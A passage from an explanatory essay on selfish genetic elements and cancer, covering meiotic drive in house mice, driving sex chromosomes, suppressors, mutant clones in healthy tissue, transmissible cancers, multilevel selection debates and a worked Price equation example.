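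One early explanation was that mice live in small, isolated groups, from which *t* often disappears by chance. The evidence for this isolation is mixed. Manser and colleagues also cite data in which *t* is rarer in larger populations, where chance should matter less. Lenington and collaborators found that females carrying *t* prefer the smell of males without it, but nobody has established that they choose mates on that basis.

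Another possibility is that single-copy carriers do worse than the model assumes. Carroll and colleagues examined this in ten large enclosures, where 234 founders competed for territory and produced nearly 2,000 offspring. The frequency of *t* among the offspring was 48.5% lower than expected with drive, and 34.3% lower than expected even with fair inheritance. Carrier males were less able to hold territories, and females tend to mate with territory holders. The enclosures were set up to study inbreeding, so the numbers of carriers were small and uneven, but a caged breeding experiment could not have revealed this disadvantage.

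The best-measured explanation concerns females that mate with several males. In *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, Manser, König and Lindholm (2020) tested the paternity of 682 litters born to free-living mice in Switzerland and found that 47% had more than one father. They estimated that the mothers of about 61% of the litters had mated with more than one male, since one male can sire a whole litter despite competition.

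In such matings, a carrier's surplus sperm no longer make up for the sperm he loses to the *t* haplotype, because another male's sperm can fertilize the eggs. In laboratory trials, carriers sired only about 11% of the pups when they competed with a normal male. If the loss of sperm were their only handicap, they would sire about 36% at *k* = 0.9, so their remaining sperm must also compete poorly.

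Only 11.8% of the 3,126 pups born during the study were carriers, compared with the 66% expected if each female mated with one male. With the measured values, the model predicts that *t* will disappear once the rate of multiple mating exceeds 58%, and *t* had been declining since the population was founded in 2002. The uncertainty range for that threshold is 52% to 74%, so the data don't establish whether *t* was going extinct, but they do show that multiple mating is enough to explain a large shortfall of carriers.

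It is less clear how much this explains elsewhere. In other natural populations, the share of litters with several fathers ranges from 4% to 47%, and *t* has existed for perhaps two million years, so multiple mating can't have eliminated it everywhere. The Swiss study also doesn't rule out the territorial disadvantage. Carriers that faced no sperm competition did as well as other males, but the comparison included only males that sired at least one pup.

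### A Y chromosome that could extinguish a population

Embryos with two copies of *t* die, which keeps it from taking over completely. A driver on the Y chromosome has no such limit, since males normally have only one Y. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, showed that such a driver could spread until no females were left.

Most species produce the two sexes in roughly equal numbers. Ronald Fisher explained this by reasoning that when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents with a genetic tendency to produce sons have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until the sexes are equally common. This reasoning applies to genes that can reach grandchildren through either sex. A Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so a male's daughters contribute nothing to its spread.

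Suppose a mutant Y chromosome gets into every working sperm of the males that carry it. These males have only sons, who all inherit the mutant Y and compete for mates as well as any other male. If each female has two offspring, the ratio of mutant to normal males doubles every generation. Starting from one mutant male in 1,000, about half of all males carry the mutant Y after ten generations. The number of females falls faster and faster, and in Hamilton's calculation fewer than one remained by the 15th generation. He conceded that two offspring per female was a severe assumption.

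An equally strong driver on the X would spread about a third as fast. It would also make the population grow at first, by increasing the proportion of females, until there were too few males to fertilise them.

Hamilton had little direct evidence for driving Y chromosomes. His main example was the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, in which a male-determining gene acts as the Y. Crosses between certain strains produced males that sired mostly sons, and sometimes only sons. In some experiments, the gene stayed at high frequency and harmed the population, but nobody had shown that it could spread when rare. In others, the excess of sons soon disappeared, perhaps because genes elsewhere in the genome suppressed the drive.

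Presgraves and colleagues report that in at least five other rodent lineages, a driving Y produces too many males, but a modified X causes some animals with a Y to develop as females. These species seem to have survived a driving Y by changing how sex is determined. Their survival is evidence that such Ys arise, but only indirect evidence that one can extinguish a wild population. If Hamilton's argument is right, direct evidence will be hard to find, because a population in which nothing stops the Y would disappear within a few generations.

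He also suggested two ways the mutant Y might be stopped. If mating is mostly local, a group that runs out of females collapses, and immigrants without the mutant Y can replace it. A mutation on another chromosome could also inactivate the driving part of the Y. By Fisher's reasoning, this mutation would spread because its carriers would produce more daughters while females were scarce. Hamilton thought repeated episodes of this kind might help explain why Y chromosomes have so few active genes.

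### Suppressors and the parliament of genes

Geneticists have since found many such suppressors. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, an X-linked driver called *Dox* disrupts Y-bearing sperm, so over 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. This rarely happens in nature because a gene on another chromosome, *Nmy*, silences *Dox*. *Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox* whose RNA folds back on itself. The cell cuts this RNA into short pieces that match *Dox* RNA and cause its destruction, much as piRNAs silence transposons. In fission yeast, some *wtf* genes no longer make the poison, only the antidote.

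Suppressors spread because genes on other chromosomes share the harm of drive but not its benefit. When a male mouse transmits *t* to 90% of his pups, a gene on chromosome 5 still reaches half of them, but most of those pups also carry *t* and may later lose offspring to it. A mutation on chromosome 5 that restores fair inheritance ends up in the same pup as *t* less often. In *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, Hartl (1975) found that when a driver kills individuals with two copies, a rare suppressor, even a partial one, always increases in frequency.

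In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that other genes keep selfish genes in check throughout the genome. When one gene gains at the organism's expense, nearly all the others lose, and a mutation that suppresses it can arise in any of them. He called them a "parliament of genes".

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested the argument with a model of genes that gain by distorting some trait of the organism, such as its sex ratio. A distorter reaches a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of a single-copy carrier's offspring, where *t* is now the strength of the bias, and reduces the carrier's fitness by *c*. It spreads when

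*t*(1 − *c*) > *c*,

which is the condition 2*kw* > 1 in other symbols. A suppressor that reduces fitness by *s* spreads when *s* < *c*. Silencing a single gene probably costs very little, so a distorter can escape suppression only if it does little harm. Distorters also tend to evolve towards greater strength, since stronger ones gain more transmission, until suppression becomes worthwhile.

This first model assumes that a suppressing mutation is always available. Scott and West then let distorters and suppressors arise by mutation at many places in the genome. If a fraction *θ* of genes would gain from a certain distortion, and distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates per gene, the average distortion over time is about *θ*/(1 − *θ*) of the maximum. They estimate *θ* at about 0.04 for genes that favour an excess of daughters in humans, so the average is roughly 4% of the maximum.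 Genome size and the overall mutation rate don't change this average, because they affect distorters and suppressors equally.

The result supports Leigh, but it does not cover all meiotic drive. Scott and West exclude drivers such as *Segregation Distorter*, which gain by killing rival sperm and get no benefit from changing the fly's traits. The evidence from such drivers is also mixed. Presgraves and colleagues point out that extensive surveys have found no clear suppressor of *t* in wild mice, or of an ancient X-linked driver in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Suppressors have had ample time to evolve in both cases.

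*t* may escape suppression partly because it is rare. At the theoretical equilibrium, one embryo in five dies from inheriting two copies. At the frequency in the Swiss population, the same formula gives less than one in 150, so a suppressor would have much less harm to prevent. If so, multiple mating keeps *t* rare but would also protect it from suppression. Rarity would not explain the case in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, and Presgraves and colleagues consider it unexplained why some drivers readily provoke suppressors and others don't.

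### Genes that profit from drive

Leigh argues that fair inheritance serves most genes, but it doesn't serve all of them. A gene next to *t* on the same chromosome also reaches 90% of a carrier male's pups, whether it helps or harms the mouse. The review *Segregation distorters* describes how neighbouring alleles gain by hitchhiking in this way, and how drivers grow into larger blocks as a result.

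Some genes near the driver strengthen it. Hartl found that a mutation that enhances drive spreads if it is close enough to the driver on the chromosome, but disappears if recombination separates them too often. *Segregation Distorter* has acquired such an enhancer, which can also cause some drive on its own. The *t* haplotype contains at least four driving genes and hundreds of others that benefit from their effect.

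The same closeness makes genes on the rival chromosome lose the most from drive, so selection there strongly favours resistance. For example, fly chromosomes with short *Responder* arrays resist *Segregation Distorter*. How much a gene benefits from fair inheritance therefore depends on which chromosome it is on and how long it stays there.

In 1991 David Haig and Alan Grafen proposed that recombination protects the genome against drive. By exchanging segments between chromosomes, it separates killer genes from the resistant targets they need. This creates suicide chromosomes, which carry a killer but no resistance to it. A gene elsewhere in the genome that increases recombination can then spread for the same reason as a suppressor of drive. On this view, defence against drive is one of the reasons organisms recombine their chromosomes as much as they do.

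The locations of known drivers fit the proposal. The *t* haplotype, *Segregation Distorter*, Ab10 and some fungal killers all include inversions, stretches of chromosome that flipped end to end and can't recombine normally with the unflipped version. In *Drosophila* species, geneticists have identified more than 20 independent drivers on sex chromosomes, which do not recombine with each other, and only one on the other chromosomes. Part of this difference arises because drivers on sex chromosomes skew the sex ratio, which is easy to notice.

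Arora and Dumont caution that causation could run in either direction. Drivers may survive mainly where recombination is already low, or they may favour mutations that reduce it. Both explanations would be consistent with recombination harming drivers made of several parts. Recombination does not protect against *wtf* genes in this way, because they contain poison and antidote in one place, and Ab10 needs recombination to drive.

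Avoiding recombination also has a drawback for the driver and its neighbours. Selection removes harmful mutations less effectively from a block that can't exchange segments, and high-quality sequences of *t*, *Segregation Distorter* and other such blocks show that these mutations have accumulated. A gene that initially benefits from its link to a driver may therefore end up stuck on a deteriorating chromosome.

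### How widespread is drive?

Presgraves and colleagues report drivers in plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals, and they expect many more. An active driver is easy to miss unless it skews the sex ratio or lies near a gene with a visible effect. A suppressed driver has no effect until a cross with another population separates it from its suppressor. A driver also becomes undetectable once it has replaced all other versions in a population, because its advantage shows only when another version is present.

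At that point, it has lost its advantage and usually decays through mutation. Some drivers persist by spreading to new positions in the genome, where they can drive again. This is partly how the *wtf* genes have lasted for over 100 million years. Two of the *Spok* genes, poison-antidote killers in the fungus *Podospora*, sit inside a giant transposon that carries them to new sites.

Arora and Dumont looked for signs of drive in existing data from laboratory mouse crosses. They found regions with unequal inheritance in 7 of 14 crosses of one design and 20 of 47 crosses of another. These numbers are an upper limit on the share with detectable drive, since errors in reading the DNA and the death of some embryos can produce the same pattern. Few cases are known in humans, whose families are too small to reveal a weak bias.

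Researchers can also search for drivers by the traces they leave in a genome. In 1992 Laurence Hurst suggested that *Stellate*, a gene with many copies on the X chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, was a former driver. A related set of genes on the Y silences it, and males that lack both are fertile, which suggested that neither existed for the fly's benefit. Experiments reported in 2025 confirmed that *Stellate* skews the sex ratio, and that it does so more strongly when it is more active.

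## In what sense do cancer cells defect from the body?

A cancer cell succeeds by leaving more descendants than its neighbours inside a single body, and those descendants nearly always die with that body, whereas transposons and meiotic drivers succeed by getting into more of the next generation of organisms. Strictly defined, a cancer is a growth that has broken through the membrane beneath its home tissue or spread to other organs. Such growths arise through somatic selection, in which some of the body's cells outreproduce others, but this selection also happens in healthy tissue, often harmlessly.

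### From one cell to a tumour

Most biologists still start from the account of cancer that Nowell (1976) gave in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*. In this account, one cell acquires a change that frees it from some of the normal controls on growth. Its descendants, called a clone, outgrow the cells around them. The clone's cells are also genetically unstable, meaning that each division is more likely than usual to introduce an error. Most of the resulting variants die because their metabolism works poorly or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant has a further advantage, and its descendants make up most of the tumour until an even more prolific variant arises. Repeated rounds of selection produce increasingly abnormal cells that can invade other tissues and resist treatment.

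Nowell's evidence that tumours start from one cell came partly from women's X chromosomes. Each cell in a woman's body uses mainly one of her two X chromosomes. Normal tissue contains some cells that use one and some that use the other, but the cells in a tumour typically all use the same one. The evidence for repeated rounds of selection was less direct. Felix Mitelman had found that several rat tumours caused by a virus gained an extra chromosome 7, then a 13 and then a 12. The cells became less specialised as chromosomes accumulated. Nowell acknowledged that this kind of correlation doesn't prove that the extra chromosomes made the tumours worse. Most researchers had also examined each tumour only once, so they had seen few of these sequences unfold.

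### Five kinds of cheating

A body depends on cells that divide, die and specialise according to shared rules. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as "cheating" on these rules, by which they mean breaking them in a way that gives the cell an advantage over other cells. They add that the word does not imply an evolved strategy. They distinguish five areas in which cells can cheat:

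| Area | Normal cells | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | divide only when the body needs new cells | keep dividing |
| Survival | die when they are damaged or no longer needed | resist the signals that trigger cell death |
| Resource use | share the blood supply and use nutrients efficiently | cause new blood vessels to grow towards them and use nutrients wastefully |
| Division of labour | specialise in a task | lose their specialisation or never acquire it |
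| Shared environment | maintain the mesh of proteins between cells | break down the mesh, which makes invasion easier |

Complex bodies have evolved at least seven times, in animals, land plants, two groups of fungi and three of algae. Aktipis and colleagues found reports of disorganised, unspecialised growths in every form of multicellular life. They therefore suspect that failed specialisation is more basic to cancer than the standard lists of its features imply.

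Much of this survey relies on what the growths look like. Researchers found dark lesions in 7 of 95 brittle stars, which are relatives of starfish. Aktipis and colleagues infer three kinds of cheating from the lesions' rapid cell division, embryonic cells and spread through the skin. These observations don't establish that breaking a particular rule gave the cells more descendants. Establishing that requires comparing the growth of mutant clones with that of the cells around them.

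### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Nowell had to reconstruct the early stages of cancer from finished tumours. Modern sequencing can detect small mutant clones in tissue that has no tumour. *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin* (Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues, 2015) reports the sequencing of 74 cancer genes in 234 samples of eyelid skin, each less than 5 square millimetres in area. Surgeons had removed the skin from four people aged 55 to 73 to correct drooping lids. Between 18% and 32% of the cells had a "driver" mutation, one that had helped its clone to expand. The skin was healthy, yet it had about 140 such mutations per square centimetre.

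The researchers identified selection by comparing mutations that change the protein a gene specifies with silent mutations, which don't. They used the number of silent mutations to estimate how many protein-changing ones to expect if neither kind affects a cell's success. If the observed number is *R* times the expected number, a fraction 1/*R* of the observed protein-changing mutations would be there anyway, and selection accounts for the remaining 1 − 1/*R*.

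Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, applied this method to the oesophagus of nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. *R* was about 2.2 for mutations that change one unit of a protein and 8.6 for those that cut the protein short. Selection therefore explains about 55% of the first kind and 88% of the second.

The clones were unexpectedly widespread, given that oesophagus cells had only about a tenth as many mutations as cells in sun-exposed skin. In middle-aged and elderly donors, 12% to 80% of oesophagus cells had a mutation in *NOTCH1*, a gene that influences whether cells specialise. Between 2% and 37% had a mutation in *TP53*, which helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying. Yet *NOTCH1* mutations appear in only about 10% of the oesophageal cancers that arise from this tissue, while *TP53* mutations appear in over 90%.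 Evidently, a mutation can spread very effectively through the oesophagus without doing much to cause cancer.

Some researchers dispute that large clones are fitter. Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, simulated human skin and concluded that many mutations are widespread simply because they arose early in life. The sizes of clones in the eyelid samples also fit a model in which clones grow and shrink by chance. Hall, Jones and Hall (2019), in *Relating evolutionary selection and mutant clonal dynamics in normal epithelia*, argued that this fit cannot rule out selection. Fitter clones soon run out of space and collide with one another, which can make the distribution of their sizes look like the result of chance.

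Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, tested the question directly by disabling the gene in scattered cells of the mouse oesophagus and tracking their descendants. Only cells in the bottom layer of this tissue divide. Each daughter either stays there and can divide again, or stops dividing, moves up and eventually falls off the surface. Let *p* be the probability that both daughters stay and *q* the probability that both leave. In all other divisions, one stays. The average number that stay is therefore

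2*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*) = 1 + *p* − *q*.

In healthy tissue, *p* equals *q* and each dividing cell replaces itself on average. If a mutation makes *p* exceed *q* by 0.05, the average clone grows about elevenfold in 50 rounds of division. Its cells need not divide any faster than their neighbours.

Abby and colleagues found this kind of imbalance. More of the mutant cells' daughters stayed in the bottom layer, although the mutants did not divide more often than normal cells. When the mutants lacked both copies of the gene, normal cells at the clone's edge also left the layer sooner, which made room for the mutants. Even after the mutants had taken over large areas, the tissue's structure was almost normal.

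A related experiment used a mutation that blocks the same signalling pathway. According to *Cell competition*, a review of this work, the mutant cells eventually replaced the entire lining of the oesophagus. A year or more later, the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours. The cells had become more crowded, and the balance between cells staying in the lining and cells leaving it had returned.

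These clones gain at the expense of neighbouring cells, but nobody has shown that they harm the body, so they do not meet the definition of defection. *Cell Competition Drives the Growth of Intestinal Adenomas in Drosophila* describes other mutant cells that do. These cells lack the gene *APC* and form benign tumours in the guts of fruit flies. The tumours grew partly by destroying the tissue around them. Clones of healthy cells in these guts reached only about a quarter of their expected size, and many disappeared.

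### Mutant clones that remove tumours

A clone that spreads through healthy tissue may even protect the body. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, gave mice water containing a mutagen found in tobacco smoke. Ten days after treatment ended, each oesophagus had hundreds of microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells. A year after treatment, each oesophagus had about one tumour.

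Cells in the missing tumours had been dividing normally and showed no sign of unusual cell death. Mice without a working immune response lost tumours at the same rate as other mice. The researchers therefore suspected that mutant clones in the surrounding tissue were pushing the tumours out. When they introduced a highly competitive mutation into that tissue, tumours disappeared faster, in proportion to how far the new clones had spread. When they used a drug to cancel the clones' advantage, more tumours survived. The drug also acts on the tumour cells, so this result would be ambiguous alone, but together the two experiments make a strong case that the clones were removing the tumours.

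More than 98% of the tumours that survived for a year had a mutation in *Notch1*, in the gene *Atp2a2*, or in both. But Abby and colleagues found that deleting *Notch1* slows tumour growth, as does an antibody that blocks its protein. Perhaps losing *Notch1* helps a tiny tumour withstand its mutant neighbours but slows its growth once it is established.

Colom and colleagues don't know whether the same thing happens in people, but they found similar small growths in otherwise healthy human oesophagus. If mutant clones remove most of these too, that would help explain why cancer is fairly rare in a tissue with so many cancer-associated mutations.

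### How bodies limit cancer

Mutant clones protect the oesophagus as a side effect of their expansion. Other defences evolved because animals with fewer cancers left more offspring. Cells have several overlapping checks on division, and a cell that starts to multiply abnormally can trigger its own death or stop dividing permanently. Neighbouring cells also defend the body. *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis*, a review, describes how healthy cells in the pancreas and intestine of mice squeeze out live cells that have a cancer-causing mutation.

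The structure of tissues also limits selection among cells. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis (2015) explains that only a small set of stem-like cells can keep dividing, largely because this prevents the kind of evolution that leads to cancer. A mutation in a skin cell already on its way to the surface will soon disappear with the cell, even if it would have made the cell divide faster.

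The immune system can destroy abnormal cells too, and Nowell gave this as one reason most variants in a tumour die. But it made no difference to the earliest tumours in the mouse oesophagus, and established tumours can exploit the inflammation from an immune response.

Aktipis argues that bodies use these defences to suppress cheating just strongly enough, and for just long enough, to reach reproductive age. Selection is weak against a cancer that appears after an animal has had most of its offspring. Casás-Selves and DeGregori (2011) add that defences became more important as animals evolved larger bodies and longer lives.

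This could explain Peto's paradox, which is that large, long-lived species don't get nearly as much cancer as their number of cells would suggest. The epidemiologist Richard Peto raised the puzzle in the 1970s. A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. If every cell had the same chance of starting a cancer each year, people would get vastly more cancer than mice, and few whales would live to old age.

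Peto's paradox, in its simplest form, is that a species' size makes no difference to its cancer risk, and recent evidence on this is divided. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze and colleagues, 2022) used records of 110,148 zoo animals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of body mass and life expectancy. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (Compton and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and found that tumours were more common in larger species. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 263 species.

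These results disagree about whether risk rises with size, but nobody has found the enormous differences that cell numbers alone would predict. Larger species must therefore have better protection per cell. Elephants, for example, have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while humans have one. Most of the extra copies arose when retrotransposon enzymes turned the gene's RNA back into DNA. It is unclear how many of these copies do anything useful.

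### Cooperation inside tumours

Cancer cells that defect from the body can still help one another. Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) collect many examples in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*. In one model of breast cancer, a tumour needed two kinds of cell to reach its full size, because one depended on a growth signal that the other released. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two cell types spread to other organs only when they were together. Cells in some brain tumours connect through long, thin tubes, which make them more resistant to radiotherapy.

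Tumour cells may benefit one another by accident, if the normal activity of each releases something the other needs. Neighbouring tumour cells are also often close relatives, so a cell that helps its neighbours mostly helps copies of its own genes. Capp and colleagues propose that tumour cells, which still have the genes healthy cells use to cooperate, can also switch those genes on in a new setting. This would explain how complicated teamwork can appear within a few years.

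Some of the examples, such as a cell feeding on another's waste, are not cooperation in the strict sense. Evolutionary biologists call a behaviour cooperation only if it evolved at least partly because it benefits others.

Tumours can also contain free riders. Some cells release substances that make blood vessels grow, which benefits every cell nearby. A cell that stops producing them saves energy and still benefits from the blood supply, much as a defective transposon uses the enzymes of intact ones. In theory, such cells can spread until the whole tumour collapses. But large tumours are common, so cells must often keep cooperating.

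### Cancers that outlive their hosts

The greatest difference between a cancer and a selfish gene is how long their gains last. The *t* haplotype has had perhaps two million years to build up its drive, but a tumour usually has a few decades at most. As Capp and colleagues point out, tumour cells die with their host, so cooperation among them has to arise afresh in each patient. The same is true of every other trait tumour cells evolve. People can inherit a mutation that makes cancer more likely, but not the traits that a parent's tumour evolved.

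A few cancers have escaped this limit because their living cells can move from one animal to another. A venereal tumour of dogs spreads during mating. Its cells all descend from a single dog, which the tumour has outlived by several thousand years. It has also acquired mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, from later hosts several times.

Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which they pass on by biting one another's faces. Biologists first recorded the older one in 1996, and it has since reduced some local populations by more than 80%. An animal's immune system normally rejects cells from another individual, which is probably why transmissible cancers are rare. Cells of the older tumour avoid rejection partly by displaying few of the surface proteins that would identify them as foreign.

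Soft-shell clams can catch a form of leukaemia from cells that drift through seawater. In 2015, Aktipis and colleagues reported that it affects up to 95% of clams in some populations in autumn, and described the origin of the diseased cells as unclear. The same year, Metzger and colleagues showed that the cells' DNA differed from that of the clams they were in and was nearly identical in diseased clams from widely separated parts of the North American coast.

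These cancers are in effect single-celled parasites descended from animals. Traits that help them infect new hosts can accumulate over many hosts' lifetimes, as in other parasites. These cancers show that cancer cells can evolve over the long term, and that only the lack of a way out of the body prevents ordinary tumours from doing so.

### Is cancer a case of multilevel selection?

Andy Gardner, and separately Max Shpak and Jie Lu, have argued that cancer is not an example of multilevel selection (selection at several levels at once), although it looks like one because selection among cells favours tumours while selection among animals favours defences against them. *Should cancer be viewed through the lens of social evolution theory?* (2022) calls their reasoning the "evolutionary dead-end" argument. Ordinary tumour cells leave nothing in later generations for selection among animals to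 act on, whereas with R2d2, selection within and among mice acts on the same allele over many generations.

Okasha (2024), in *Cancer and the Levels of Selection*, finds the case against multilevel selection powerful but thinks that cancer can still count as a conflict between cell and organism. He draws on the presumed link between cancer and the origin of multicellular life. When cells first began to live in groups, a cell that divided faster than the rest could also have contributed more cells to the next generation of groups. Selection among groups would then have favoured ways to suppress such cells. Although a tumour today has no evolutionary future, cancer occurs when these ancient controls fail. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, replied that the concept of multilevel selection has caused confusion since the 1960s, when V. C. Wynne-Edwards assumed that selection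 between groups must completely cancel selection within them.

This disagreement is largely about timescale. Over many generations of animals, an ordinary tumour is an evolutionary dead end, as Gardner says. But within one animal's lifetime, its cells multiply while harming the body, which is enough to count as defection.

Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, examined the strong claim that selection among cells is the fundamental process behind tumours. He concluded that tumour cells are at best a minimal case of a population evolving by natural selection, because they don't develop sufficiently complex adaptations.

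Lean and Plutynski (2016), in *The evolution of failure*, replied that Germain had focused too narrowly on single cells and that the answer depends on the scale considered. In their view, cancer is both a product of selection among cells and a by-product of how animals evolved. Animal cells can change their identity, and animal bodies consist of semi-independent modules. Both features help embryos develop, and tumours exploit them. This reply partly supports Germain, because it implies that selection among animals built many of a tumour's most complex abilities and selection among cells only reactivated them. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, describe selection in cancer at several levels, from parts of cells to collections of organisms.

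Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, object on empirical grounds that the traits on which selection would act in precancerous cells have been hard to demonstrate. A mutation that promotes growth often triggers other controls that cancel the advantage, so the clone may never expand. They also point out that cells depend heavily on their surroundings and that some stages of cancer have little to do with new mutations. For example, tumour cells can spread by switching on a programme that embryonic cells use to move, and they can switch it off again.

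The sequencing of normal tissue answers the first objection for some genes, and Bertolaso and Dieli concede there is evidence of selection there. The mouse experiments with *Notch1* are more direct, since they measured the advantage and found its cause. Dependence on surroundings is not in itself a problem for the evolutionary account, because fitness always depends on the environment. Changes without mutation are a bigger problem for it, because selection can act on them only if cells pass them on when they divide, and an effect that disappears when the surroundings change doesn't meet that condition.

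A study published in *Nature* in March 2026 suggests that a tumour's surroundings can strongly affect whether it survives. The University of Cambridge reports that early tumours in the mouse oesophagus release stress signals, and supporting cells beneath them respond as if to a wound, building a fibrous scaffold that helps the tumours survive. Blocking the signals greatly reduced the number of tumours that survived. The scaffold alone gave healthy cells some tumour-like properties, even though they had no cancer-causing mutations. The tumours still began with mutations, which the researchers had caused by exposing the mice to a chemical from tobacco smoke, and the scaffold influenced which mutant clones survived.

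## Which conditions do the three cases share?

Transposons, meiotic drivers and cancer cells use different mechanisms, but the same general rules of selection apply to all three. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements: members of a population must vary, the variation must be heritable, and the differences must affect survival and reproduction. Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux* starts from these requirements to review what selection can act on.

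These requirements are not enough for defection. Lewontin's recipe takes for granted that the members of a population reproduce separately, which is often untrue of the parts of an organism. A part that evolves may also do the organism no harm. If it does, selection among organisms may remove it before it becomes common. Adding these points gives five candidate conditions:

| Condition | Transposons | Meiotic drivers | Cancer |
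|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable variation among parts | Met: new copies inherit differences in how readily they move | Met: a driver and its rival sit on matching chromosomes | Met within one body, but nearly all the variation dies with it |
| Independent replication | Met: the element adds copies at new sites | Met only in a broad sense: the driver takes an unequal share of offspring without extra copying | Met: a cell can divide or persist while its neighbours do not |
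| Local fitness advantage | Met while the element is active | Met while a rival version is present | Met: the clone leaves more cells than its neighbours |
| Costs that fall on the whole | Varies: some insertions break genes, many do little | Usually met: fewer sperm, dead embryos or smaller litters | Met by tumours, but not by many mutant clones in healthy tissue |
| Selection on the whole too weak or too late | Too weak at first: one copy costs little, or sex carries the element into new lineages | Too weak while the driver is rare, often stronger once carriers mate with each other | Often too late: many cancers appear after most reproduction is over |

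Drivers fit badly under independent replication, and cancer fits badly under heritable variation.

### Extra copies and unequal shares

In *Genetic conflicts*, McLaughlin and Malik sort selfish genetic elements by the kind of advantage they have. Elements with an over-replication advantage, such as transposons, copy themselves more often than the rest of the genome is copied. Elements with a transmission distortion advantage, such as meiotic drivers, get into more than their share of descendants by eliminating or outracing their competitors.

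Some plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome, use the elimination strategy without making extra copies of themselves. When the bacterium divides, one daughter cell may fail to receive the plasmid. These plasmids encode a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote, and both daughters inherit some toxin. Only a daughter with the plasmid can make more antidote, so one without it soon runs out and dies. As a result, a larger share of the surviving cells carry the plasmid.

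A separate route into the next generation can also be enough. Plants and animals almost always inherit mitochondria from the mother alone, so males rarely pass on mitochondrial DNA. In some plants that produce both pollen and ovules, mitochondrial mutations stop pollen production, which diverts resources to the ovules that transmit mitochondria. As male fertility declines, selection favours genes in the cell nucleus that restore it. Independent replication should therefore include any difference in copying or transmission, and meiotic drivers meet the condition under this definition.

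Cancer belongs with the over-replicators, but it lacks their long-term inheritance. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, argue that this makes most cancers unlike the cheats in other cooperative groups. Selection among tumour cells is brief. It is also inconsistent, because conditions vary too much across the tumour and from month to month for cells to adapt steadily to any of them. Cancers therefore arise where an animal's defences happen to be weakest, with "no cleverness" in how they evolve. Transmissible cancers are the exception. The argument implies a limit on how sophisticated a tumour can become, but an unsophisticated tumour can still kill its host.

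### Weighing gains inside groups against losses between them

Whether a harmful part becomes more common depends on how its gain inside each whole compares with the loss to the wholes that contain it. The Price equation separates these two effects. George Price published it in 1970 and applied it to several levels of selection in 1972. It works for any population divided into groups, such as cells divided among bodies. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, gives a two-level form that uses these quantities:

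- *q*ₛ, the frequency of a trait in group *s*;
- Δ*q*ₛ, the change in that frequency inside the group over one generation;
- *W*ₛ, the group's output, meaning how much it contributes to the next generation for its size;
- *q* and *W*, the averages of *q*ₛ and *W*ₛ over the whole population.

The change in the trait's overall frequency is then

Δ*q* = Cov(*W*ₛ, *q*ₛ)/*W* + E(*W*ₛ × Δ*q*ₛ)/*W*.

The first term is the between-group term. Cov is the covariance, the average of the products *W*ₛ × *q*ₛ minus the product of the average *W*ₛ and the average *q*ₛ. The covariance is negative when groups with more of the trait have lower output. The second term is the within-group term, where E is the average over groups.

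Suppose two groups are the same size, but 20% of the first and 60% of the second are cheaters. Inside each group, cheaters multiply 1.5 times as fast as cooperators. Cheaters also reduce their group's output, which is 0.9 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. The average frequency of cheaters is 40% and the average output is 0.8.

For the between-group term, the average of the products is (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6)/2, or 0.30. The product of the averages is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The covariance is therefore −0.02, and dividing by 0.8 gives −0.025.

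For the within-group term, the cheaters' share of the first group rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 1.5)/(0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8), or 0.273, an increase of 0.073. In the other group, it rises from 0.6 to 0.692 by the same calculation, an increase of 0.092. Weighting each increase by the group's output gives an average of (0.9 × 0.073 + 0.7 × 0.092)/2, or 0.065, and dividing by 0.8 gives +0.081.

The sum is +0.056, so cheaters increase from 40% to about 45.6% of the population, even though the group with more of them contributes less. Cheaters would stop increasing only if that group's output dropped from 0.7 to below about 0.39.

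Now suppose that each group starts from one cell and no mutations occur. Every group consists entirely of cheaters or entirely of cooperators. Cheaters have no cooperators in their group to outgrow, so Δ*q*ₛ is zero in every group and the within-group term vanishes. The between-group term also becomes larger, because the groups differ as much as possible. In the example, output falls by 0.05 for every 10 percentage points of cheaters. Extrapolating gives an output of 1.0 for pure cooperators and 0.5 for pure cheaters. If 40% of the groups are cheaters, the between-group term is −0.15, and cheaters fall to 25% in one generation.

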